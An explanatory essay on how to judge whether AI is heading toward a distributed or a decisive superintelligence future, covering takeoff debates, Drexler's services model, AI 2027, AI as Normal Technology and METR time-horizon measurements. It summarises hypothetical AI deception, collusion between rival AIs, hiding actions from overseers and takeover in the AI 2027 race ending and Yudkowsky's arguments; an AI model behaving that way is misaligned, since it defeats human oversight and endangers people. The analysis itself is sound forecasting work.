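# Weak and distributed AI or decisive superintelligence: how to judge which scenario is unfolding

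## The two scenarios and the terms used to describe them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or planning an experiment. AI systems have become much more capable over the past decade, and researchers disagree about where this leads. Much of the disagreement is about how AI will affect the distribution of power. AI could be like electricity, which many companies, governments and households use and which none of them can use to overpower all the others. Or it could give the first developer to build a sufficiently capable system the means to rule everyone else.

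Anyone who makes decisions about AI has to act on some view of which scenario is unfolding. For example, a government may have to decide whether to let companies publish the trained parameters of their best models. If AI stays limited, publication mostly spreads a useful tool. But if a little more progress would let a single user overpower a state, publication would be a disaster, and leaving the model with one company might be too.

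In the Distributed scenario, many actors have AI systems, but the systems stay too limited for any one system or owner to transform the world alone. In the Decisive scenario, one actor or AI system gains superintelligence, which gives it enough power to override everyone else. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is close to the Distributed scenario, and *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is close to the Decisive one.

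### The vocabulary

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers use a higher threshold, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites experts who expect superintelligence to surpass the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters here because an AI that outthinks any individual could still lose to several billion people who have institutions, armies and slightly weaker AI of their own.

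A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough to achieve complete world domination. Its holder might not use it. Amadori and colleagues quote some experts who hope that a winning coalition of democracies would offer its rivals a deal instead of striking them. A singleton is the political order that could follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for a world with one decision-making agency at the top, able to fend off every threat to its rule and to control the main features of the world. A world government that every state had freely joined would count, so a singleton need not come from conquest or from AI.

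Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. Recursive self-improvement can go on for years without an explosion, though people often confuse the two. Suppose each new generation of AI does research twice as fast as the last, and the first successor takes twelve months to build. If every later generation requires the same amount of research, the next three take six months, three months and six weeks. In this idealised case, an unlimited number of generations arrive within two years. If the research required doubles each time, every generation takes twelve months, so improvement is rapid but its pace is constant. If it quadruples, the next two generations take two years and four years. An explosion therefore depends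 on whether AI's research speed grows faster than the amount of research each new generation requires.

Takeoff is the period between AI that matters a little and AI that matters overwhelmingly. Writers measure its speed in two ways. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses elapsed time. According to a note by Daniel Kokotajlo for the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. The world economy usually grows about 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%.

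Christiano's "slow" takeoff could therefore fit inside Bostrom's moderate one, and the term does not imply that institutions would have decades to adapt. The blog essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would go from doing 20% of human jobs (by economic value) to doing all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

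The terms unipolar and multipolar describe where power ends up. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of exploring multipolar futures, places them at the ends of a spectrum. At the unipolar extreme, one global authority controls a single superintelligent system and keeps order through surveillance. At the multipolar extreme, many AI agents, people and institutions cooperate under shared rules with nobody in charge. A world with a few separate national AI projects lies between the two.

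Diffusion is the spread of a technology into products, organisations and habits after its invention. It can lag far behind capability. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange about takeoff, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, gives the example of vaccines, which researchers can already design in a day, with bureaucracy accounting for the rest of the wait. Wide diffusion doesn't imply many owners. Every office in the world could use the same company's model while only that company could change it or switch it off.

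### Capability and concentration are separate questions

The Distributed scenario makes two claims, one about capability (AI stays limited) and one about ownership (many actors hold it). The Decisive scenario makes the opposite claim on both points. The claims can also be combined differently, as limited AI held by few actors or superintelligence held by many, so there are four possible outcomes. "Limited" here means short of superintelligence, so it includes AI far better than today's.

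| | Many actors hold the AI | One actor or a few hold the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited AI** | The Distributed scenario. Example: thousands of firms and public bodies use comparable models from many suppliers for office work, coding and diagnosis. | Example: three companies own the AI that does most paid work and collect most of the income, though states can still tax them or close them down. |
| **Strong AI (superintelligence)** | Example: several rival states and firms each run superhuman AI services, and none can overpower the rest. | The Decisive scenario. Example: one developer's AI speeds up its own research until nobody can resist the owner, or the AI itself. |

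Limited but concentrated AI gets less attention than it deserves. Amadori and colleagues describe one reason to take it seriously, the "intelligence curse" of Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, which starts from an analogy with oil. Rulers who get their wealth from oil depend little on a productive population, so they have less reason to provide schools or freedoms. If owners of capital could rent AI workers for every industry, they too could produce wealth without the public, and ordinary people would lose the leverage that comes from being needed. The argument requires only AI that can do ordinary jobs, not a superintelligence or an owner who could defeat an army.

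Strong but distributed AI is a compromise with its own dangers. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists them: many actors would have AI-enhanced biotechnology and cyberattack tools, any of them might attempt a takeover, and each could pursue its own interest in ways that leave everyone worse off. The essay compares these with the dangers of a single actor controlling strong AI, such as permanently locked-in values, a single point of failure, and rivals with a motive to strike before the takeover is complete. The essay also invites readers to apply for Foresight Institute grants for multipolar technology, so it is not neutral, but it concedes that the two sets of risks are hard to weigh against each other.

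Evidence about capability should be kept separate from evidence about concentration. A model passing a much harder test is the first kind, and a rival matching it three months later is the second. Someone who reads the harder test as a sign of the Decisive scenario, without asking how far behind the rivals are, has considered only one axis of the table.

### From Good to Drexler

The idea of an intelligence explosion is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), the British mathematician Irving John Good, then working at Oxford, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The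 paper first appeared in 1965, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, though he worried about whether it would be docile enough to explain how to control it. His argument does not establish how fast machines would improve or who would own them, and it is consistent with ten rival laboratories each owning an ultraintelligent machine.

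In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how fast AI would improve and who would own it. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI might improve itself abruptly and leave everyone else behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many parts spread across the economy, not from a single program invented on a particular day. The debate has iconic status among transhumanists, according to the blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, but Hanson's side has aged awkwardly because he expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading.

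Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership in 2014. He explored at length the threat from an AI that improves itself and acts in the world as an agent with goals, and his book established much of the vocabulary people still use to discuss it.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave a new argument for the gradual view. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would produce almost as much growth and military capability, so the incredibly intelligent AI would arrive in a world that its predecessors had already transformed. Christiano associated a decisive strategic advantage with a fast takeoff, in which weaker systems have almost no effect compared with the first incredibly intelligent one.

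In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay passage by passage and mainly objected to the step from technology to impact. He argued that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have far less than 10% of the impact. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, added little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have never built a spaceship. He also argued that strategy has thresholds, because an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait to act until it could hide everything.

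Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers build AI to be useful and will collect the gains at each step. Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select early humans for the ability to build nuclear plants either, yet humans gained it with relatively few new genes. He concluded that there must be designs in which a small change brings ability in many fields at once.

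Yudkowsky presented his counterexamples as possibilities that nobody had ruled out. They establish little more than that a smooth lead-up is not guaranteed, and how likely one is remains open. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Economic history gives little help in deciding between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views. Kokotajlo looked for times when world output doubled over some period without ever having doubled over a period four times as long before. He found two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, based on sparse data, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. The absence of any in the five thousand years since fits Christiano's view, and it also fits Yudkowsky's, because he expects output to stay on trend until an AI abruptly ends the world. A four-year doubling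 of world output would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky, but the lack of one so far favors neither side.

In Yudkowsky's view, the danger comes from an AI that acts as an agent with its own plans. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler doubted that anybody needs to build such an agent. He started from the services AI companies provide, such as translation, image recognition and internet search. His model, comprehensive AI services, extends these to every task people want done, including developing new services.

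Drexler argued that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can eventually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. Each advance in AI would then help produce the next. This does not require a single system that rewrites its own code, because the research tasks are only loosely connected, none of them requires universal competence, and the improvement happens across the whole collection of tools. He argued that a self-transforming agent would be harder to build than this collection and would offer nothing of value that the collection lacked.

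A translation service, for example, could be superhuman and still bounded. It might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate superbly, but its task ends when it produces the translation. Developers who optimise it for quality and efficiency push it to spend its computation on translating, and acquiring resources or resisting shutdown would interfere with that. Because the development process is separate, the translator can be a fixed product that people test before release.

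Drexler thought AI could be dangerous in this scenario too. Criminals could use AI services, militaries could use them in destabilising ways, and someone could still use them to build the dangerous agent. He hoped that by then a well-prepared world would also have security services at a superintelligent level.

Drexler's model belongs in the strong row of the two-by-two table, since its services reach superintelligence and he saw no obvious limit to the pace of improvement. Its column is less clear, because he spread the work over many systems but held that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. A company that owned every service would be in the strong and concentrated cell even if it had no superintelligent agent. The Distributed scenario requires many owners, so counting separate AI products cannot show whether it is unfolding.

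In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler looked back at his own abstract model and judged that it fitted reality quite well, although large language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. A single model that translates, writes code and gives advice fits the idea of a bounded service less well than a dedicated translation system does.

### Three doctrines and their places in the table

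Amadori and colleagues sort current expert opinion into three doctrines. They worked mainly from public statements, so their sorting shows which views exist but not how common each one is. They are also advocates, writing from ControlAI and Conjecture and ending with a call for urgent international coordination.

According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others, because automated research widens its lead and that lead then gives it military superiority. This is the Decisive scenario with a human owner in charge. The doctrine's adherents assume that the owner will be able to control the AI.

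Adherents of the extinction doctrine reject that assumption. They expect a similar pace of progress, but think that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and end up extinct or permanently powerless. The table has no axis for control, so the doctrine falls across two cells. In one version, a single AI system cooperates until it is strong enough to seize power, and then does so. This is the Decisive scenario with the AI as the winner. In the other, people gradually hand over economic, political and social functions to many AI systems until no human can take them back. This version belongs under strong and distributed AI, and its outcome is just as bad even though nobody ever held a decisive lead.

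Adherents of the replacement doctrine, the loosest of the three, expect AI to take over some or most human tasks while states, markets and the basic structure of the economy survive. Most of them fall in the limited row, across both of its cells. Optimists expect workers to adapt as they did to earlier machines, which fits the Distributed scenario, while pessimists expect mass unemployment, with the wealth going to whoever owns the AI.

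Some of the people Amadori and colleagues place in the limited row fit it badly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both written essays in which AI automates most jobs and greatly speeds up science, yet the geopolitical order holds. That is closer to strong and distributed AI than to limited AI. Amodei appears under all three doctrines, since he has also written that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable advantage, and has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, including from misuse, at 10 to 25%.

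## Writing down what each scenario predicts

Dario Amodei can appear under all three doctrines partly because they are so loosely defined. Someone who predicts that AI will "transform society" never has to admit a mistake, because the prediction has no deadline and no definition of a transformation. To judge which scenario is unfolding, it helps to break each one into steps and write down what people would observe if each step happened and if it didn't.

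It also helps to record predicted dates separately from predicted mechanisms. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 and then speed it up tenfold. If the takeover comes in 2031, the forecaster was wrong about the date but may still be right about the tenfold speed-up.

The two most discussed statements of these scenarios appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025. Both are far more specific than a doctrine, but their supporters could still explain away evidence against them.

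### The steps in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains AI to be good at AI research and uses it to build better AI, which speeds up its progress. It keeps its best models in-house, so the public can't see the speedup.

Kokotajlo and colleagues use a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up progress on algorithms. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much of this progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier takes into account the time needed for experiments but leaves out progress from more computing power, which they think makes up about half of the total. A multiplier of 10 therefore gives an AI research acceleration (how many times faster AI capabilities improve because AI helps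 with the research) of only about 5.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain has | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a strong coder that needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best human research engineers but much worse at deciding what to study | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | A workforce of Agent-3 copies that does most of the research | 10 |
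| August 2027 | AI better than people at every cognitive part of AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person | 50 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence, if the company keeps racing | |

The story allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four times faster, because research also needs good judgement and computing time. Even with a high multiplier, the technology has limits. If the cost of training a given model had been halving every year, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the gains ran out.

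In February 2027 China steals Agent-2. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story, is two months behind by August. In October a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be working against OpenBrain, and the story splits when a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the race ending of Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims while appearing loyal to people. Agent-5 wins officials' trust mainly by being extremely useful to them. The American and Chinese AIs each convince their own side that the other is building terrifying weapons. Both governments set up special economic zones without the usual regulations, where factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The two AIs then arrange a peace treaty that replaces them both with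 a single successor that serves their aims. This successor has no rival, and it kills humanity in 2030.

That is the Decisive scenario with an AI as the winner. But the winner comes from a bargain between two AIs, and the Chinese one was only mildly superhuman in early 2028, so a follower that is clearly behind may still be worth bargaining with.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that let half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside specialists in alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend. Humans stay in control, but that control lies mostly with the committee. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the committee to the AIs in the race ending, because each gets to shape everyone who comes later. Both endings therefore concentrate power, and Kokotajlo and colleagues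 recommend neither as a plan.

The year in the title of AI 2027 is the one Kokotajlo and colleagues considered most likely, but their median estimates were later. They also thought the leap from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that surpasses all humans, which takes about a year in the story, could plausibly go five times slower or faster. The end of 2027 could therefore pass without superintelligence, and the mechanism they describe could still be right. Some intermediate claims are easier to check. For example, they wrote that if the trend in AI's time horizon (the length of software task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person) kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 complete with 80% reliability tasks that take a skilled person years.

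### The claims in *AI as Normal Technology*

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades. Their thesis is a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. Events can refute the description and the prediction but not the prescription, so it helps to notice which of the three a given sentence belongs to.

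*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion, which people often lump together. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products and applications. Diffusion, as the paper defines it, starts only once products exist, and it may require firms and institutions to reorganise themselves. Narayanan's slides for a talk of the same title split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, which makes four stages. His example of a method is a language model, and his example of a product is an AI code editor. In early adoption, individuals use AI to make simple apps, and by the end of adaptation the world has adjusted to extremely personalised software.

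Each stage has a different constraint on its speed. Invention can stall because researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Applications need real-world experience, which can be slow to gather. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars learned through a similar loop, in which better driving produced data that improved the driving further, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Diffusion then depends on organisations changing their habits, which they still have to do themselves however much the model improves.

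This is why Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on exam scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at. The work that would change the profession most if AI took it over, such as preparing a legal filing, has no single correct answer to score.

They also want to stop using the word "intelligence", because it is hard to define across species, let alone place on a single scale. They think what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, thanks to knowledge and tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, since AI is one of those tools.

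Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answers the complaint that the word is too vague to use in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He points out that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. This answers that complaint well. It doesn't address the other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because they accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely but deny that capability has to turn into power. People decide what an AI system may control, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep withholding control however capable the system becomes.

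Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that speed of calculation decides chess games, but that chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election, and good human teams are already close to that limit.

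The persuasion prediction is harder to refute than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor object to an evaluation in which subjects who were persuaded lost nothing, or at most a £20 bonus that went to charity, since people often give to charity willingly. By that standard, an AI that raises more donations than professional fundraisers would not refute their prediction, but one that regularly talks employees into handing over their passwords would come much closer.

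Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has become vaguer since they made it. Alexander objected that evolution never pushed humans towards perfect forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that human ability isn't fixed by biology, and that better AI can improve human forecasters too. That is a fair point about human progress, but it weakens the test, because a human team with access to the best AI could copy its answers and never lose. The prediction can only fail if the humans are restricted to simple automated tools, which is what the original wording suggests.

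A more general difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor don't want their thesis judged by news about capabilities, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. When disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 sent people to their essay, they told those readers that they might have misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against it either. They also decline to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think such scenarios only make sense within the other side's worldview. Evidence about adoption can still count against the thesis, though it may sound unfalsifiable. Their original essay called the adoption rate of new AI applications a key metric to track, and rapid adoption in work where mistakes have serious consequences would be strong evidence against them.

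### What both sides expected before strong AI

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, participants including Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team, Sayash Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for near-term predictions on which the two camps strongly disagreed, but couldn't find any. Both teams then wrote a joint article with Carlini, published that November.

Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, base the agreement on a definition. "Strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper, including learning new tasks and working without supervision. Until it exists, both sides expected AI to behave like a normal technology:

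- AI mostly works as a tool and can't operate alone for long periods.
- When AI automates part of AI research, something else becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up but not dramatically.
- People whose tasks AI takes over can usually switch to others, and industries hand over work gradually.
- By 2027 or 2028, AI may outscore the best humans on all the capability benchmarks that the leading companies were citing in 2025.
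- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI probably doesn't arrive before 2029. Early that year the world looks much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it within ten years. Their other points of agreement mostly concern safety and policy.

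About a year later, the last prediction in the list already looks too cautious about science. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, a November 2026 review of the year's events, the philosopher Dan Williams reports that AI produced a computer-checked proof that appears to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions in mathematics. He also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, then found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another problem in the set, and that others have independently verified it. Nobody who expected AI to be unable to make discoveries in 2029 was expecting this in 2026, though a strict reader could answer that mathematics isn't science and that a person was involved in the second proof.

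The prediction about research speed is harder to score. Williams cites an assessment by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025 and, with some uncertainty, attributed most of the current acceleration to AI itself. That fits the forecast that most existing benchmarks would soon be too easy. But Lifland and colleagues never defined "dramatically", so both sides can say they expected a doubling.

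Both sides predicted that society would change little before strong AGI. That has held up so far, so an uneventful 2026 gives little reason to favor either side. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania grants that people who forecast very fast improvement in AI were right, but he takes the absence of growth and job losses as support for the normal view. That absence would be strong evidence only if AI had already automated its own research and the world still looked ordinary years later.

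Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly direct about what would change their minds. Lifland and colleagues write that the normal view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if strong AGI is developed and in use within the decade. They also quote an earlier admission by Narayanan and Kapoor that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. This is a concession, because Narayanan and Kapoor otherwise insist that their disagreement with the other side isn't about self-improvement. They expect bottlenecks outside the AI, such as the need for real-world data, to slow progress even if AI redesigns itself.

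The other side gives no such condition in the joint article, though its members have changed their dates. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's median forecasts for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. By November 2025, after new events and improvements to their model, the medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033. These later dates don't change the mechanism they predict. The strongest evidence against that mechanism would be AI doing nearly all of the research at a leading company for a year or two without capabilities accelerating markedly.

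### Five links to test

The dispute is over a chain of five claims about what happens after AI becomes good at research: AI automates AI research, progress then accelerates, the leader stays ahead, its lead gives it power, and society changes fast. Each claim should be paired with an observation that would support it and one that would undermine it.

| Link | Would count for it | Would count against it |
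|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | A leading developer takes its human researchers off a project and the work barely slows. | AI writes nearly all the code for several years, but the results still depend on which experiments people choose. |
| Progress then accelerates | Capabilities improve more each year than the year before, while computing power grows at its usual rate. | AI does most of the research and yearly gains stay level, because experiments take as long as ever. |
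| The leader stays ahead | The gap in capability between the leader and its closest rival widens with each generation. | Rivals match each new model within months and the gap in capability stays level or shrinks. |
| The lead becomes power | An actor a few months ahead can break into systems that others defend with slightly older AI, and no government can stop it. | Defenders with older AI keep it out, and a government can still shut the developer down. |
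| Society changes fast | Within a year or two of a new capability, firms hand over whole jobs to AI, including jobs where mistakes are costly. | Capabilities rise for years while AI does a small share of working hours and economic growth stays ordinary. |

People often use evidence about one link to argue about another. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania observes that people who think AI is a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect abundance or catastrophe listen to people in the industry. One of his critics pointed instead to the exponential growth in measures of AI capability. Capability trends are evidence about the first two links, and market indicators are mainly evidence about the fifth, so both can be accurate without resolving the disagreement.

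For the first link, the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence, because people may still be doing the part that matters. A better measure is how much research would slow if humans were removed completely. *AI 2027* estimates 50% for June 2027 in its story, when the multiplier is already 10. A developer could estimate the same figure for its own teams. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to take a gradually larger role in AI development, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins, so their view fits a gradual fall in that figure but not a sudden one.

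The third link depends on how one measures a lead. The usual measure is frontier lag, the number of months a follower needs to match a level of capability the leading developer has already reached. DeepCent's lag in August 2027 is only two months, but OpenBrain is by then making algorithmic progress at 25 times the normal speed, so those two months amount to about four years of ordinary progress. A constant lag in months therefore becomes a growing gap in capability if the second link holds, but not if progress stays at its usual pace.

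The two statements clash most directly at the fourth link. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a system that misbehaves gets redesigned early. In the race ending, Agent-5 passes every such test because it is better at seeming trustworthy than anyone is at checking. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine the inside of a system and better AI also helps to detect deception. Which view is right depends on whether detection methods improve as fast as the systems they examine, which researchers can measure.

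Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but it is a serious gap for anyone using the essay to rule out the Decisive scenario, since military force and cyberattacks are the most obvious ways to turn a lead in AI into power.

The fifth link is less tied to the others than its place in the table suggests. An AI company can adopt its own models at once, without having to convince customers, so OpenBrain gets through most of the chain before the public has seen its best systems. Even in the race ending, new medicines still have to go through the US drug regulator, which feels painfully slow to the AIs, but the factories grow fast because governments suspend the rules in the special zones. Slow diffusion is therefore weak evidence against the first four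 links, though it is good evidence against a sudden change in most people's working lives.

The Decisive scenario requires all of the first four links to hold. If each had a 70% chance (an invented number) of holding once the earlier ones had held, the chance of all four holding would be 24%. Someone can therefore think each link is fairly likely to hold and still expect at least one to fail.

### Whether the sceptics dispute the direction

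Williams describes what he calls the superintelligence perspective as three claims: AI will automate most AI research within a few years and greatly speed up progress, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim is about both the direction of AI development and its speed and scale. Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics who take current AI seriously, and counts Narayanan among them. But he thinks their best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual, not that AI is developing in a different direction.

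He also cites a forecast that proved too sceptical. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. This is a reason not to treat slower progress as the safe assumption, though one missed forecast about mathematics doesn't discredit every doubt about AI's effect on the economy.

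Williams is right about most of the chain. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation in AI research to grow, accept that capabilities will keep rising, and expect profound social effects in time. He is less convincing about the link from capability to power. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment. They expect people to stay in charge, so their forecast differs from the race ending in its outcome, not just its timing. Williams's three claims also don't cover who owns the AI. All three could come true while several rivals coexist, in which case AI would be strong but distributed, and this would not be the Decisive scenario.

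Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 against looking for a position halfway between the two camps. They think the two views rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, so mixing them may be inconsistent. If they are mistaken, they expect to be entirely wrong rather than slightly off. They also feel that they already hold the moderate position, because they compared AI to electricity in the second sentence of their essay.

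The warning applies to anyone who averages the dates. If one side expects upheaval around 2030 and the other expects gradual change over several decades, neither account supports a date in the 2040s. But some mixtures are coherent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept their case for slow economic change and reject their case that AI is controllable, because the arguments barely overlap. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* reports that many readers have done so. Those readers doubt the fifth link and still worry about the fourth. Someone else might expect AI to automate research and speed it up, but also expect rivals to copy every advance within weeks. That person accepts the first two links, rejects the third, and should expect many groups to have superintelligence.

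## Checking how capable and reliable current AI is

All of these positions rest partly on a judgement about how capable AI is today. The Distributed scenario requires AI to stay "too limited" to transform the world alone, a phrase vague enough to fit almost any test result. The claim is easier to check against a list of what acting alone would require. A system would have to finish long projects reliably without help, have some way to affect the physical world, and keep going while people or other AI systems tried to stop it.

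An AI's owner can fill some of these gaps. For example, a company with thousands of staff can supply judgement and physical labour that its AI lacks. So if an AI fails one requirement, that is stronger evidence against an AI taking over by itself than against a company or state using AI to take over.

### Long tasks without help

The usual measure of the first requirement is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the procedure. METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent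 (a model connected to tools that let it work through many steps) then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 80%.

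A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that AI can do two hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people METR times know little about the project beforehand, like a new hire or a freelancer, and so take longer than someone who knows it well.

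The 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

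Doubling the length of tasks AI can complete every 3.6 months is very fast, but it falls well short of the claim in *AI 2027* that AI could complete years-long tasks with 80% reliability by March 2027. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, could complete tasks of about four hours with that reliability. A year of growth at this rate would raise that to about 40 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. If the prediction fails, that would suggest the trend hasn't sped up as the claim required, but the rest of the scenario's mechanism could still be right.

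The models did worse on the update's tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two kinds of task are too few to show whether AI has good judgement in general. But designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the first failure is evidence that models can't yet do all of that research unaided.

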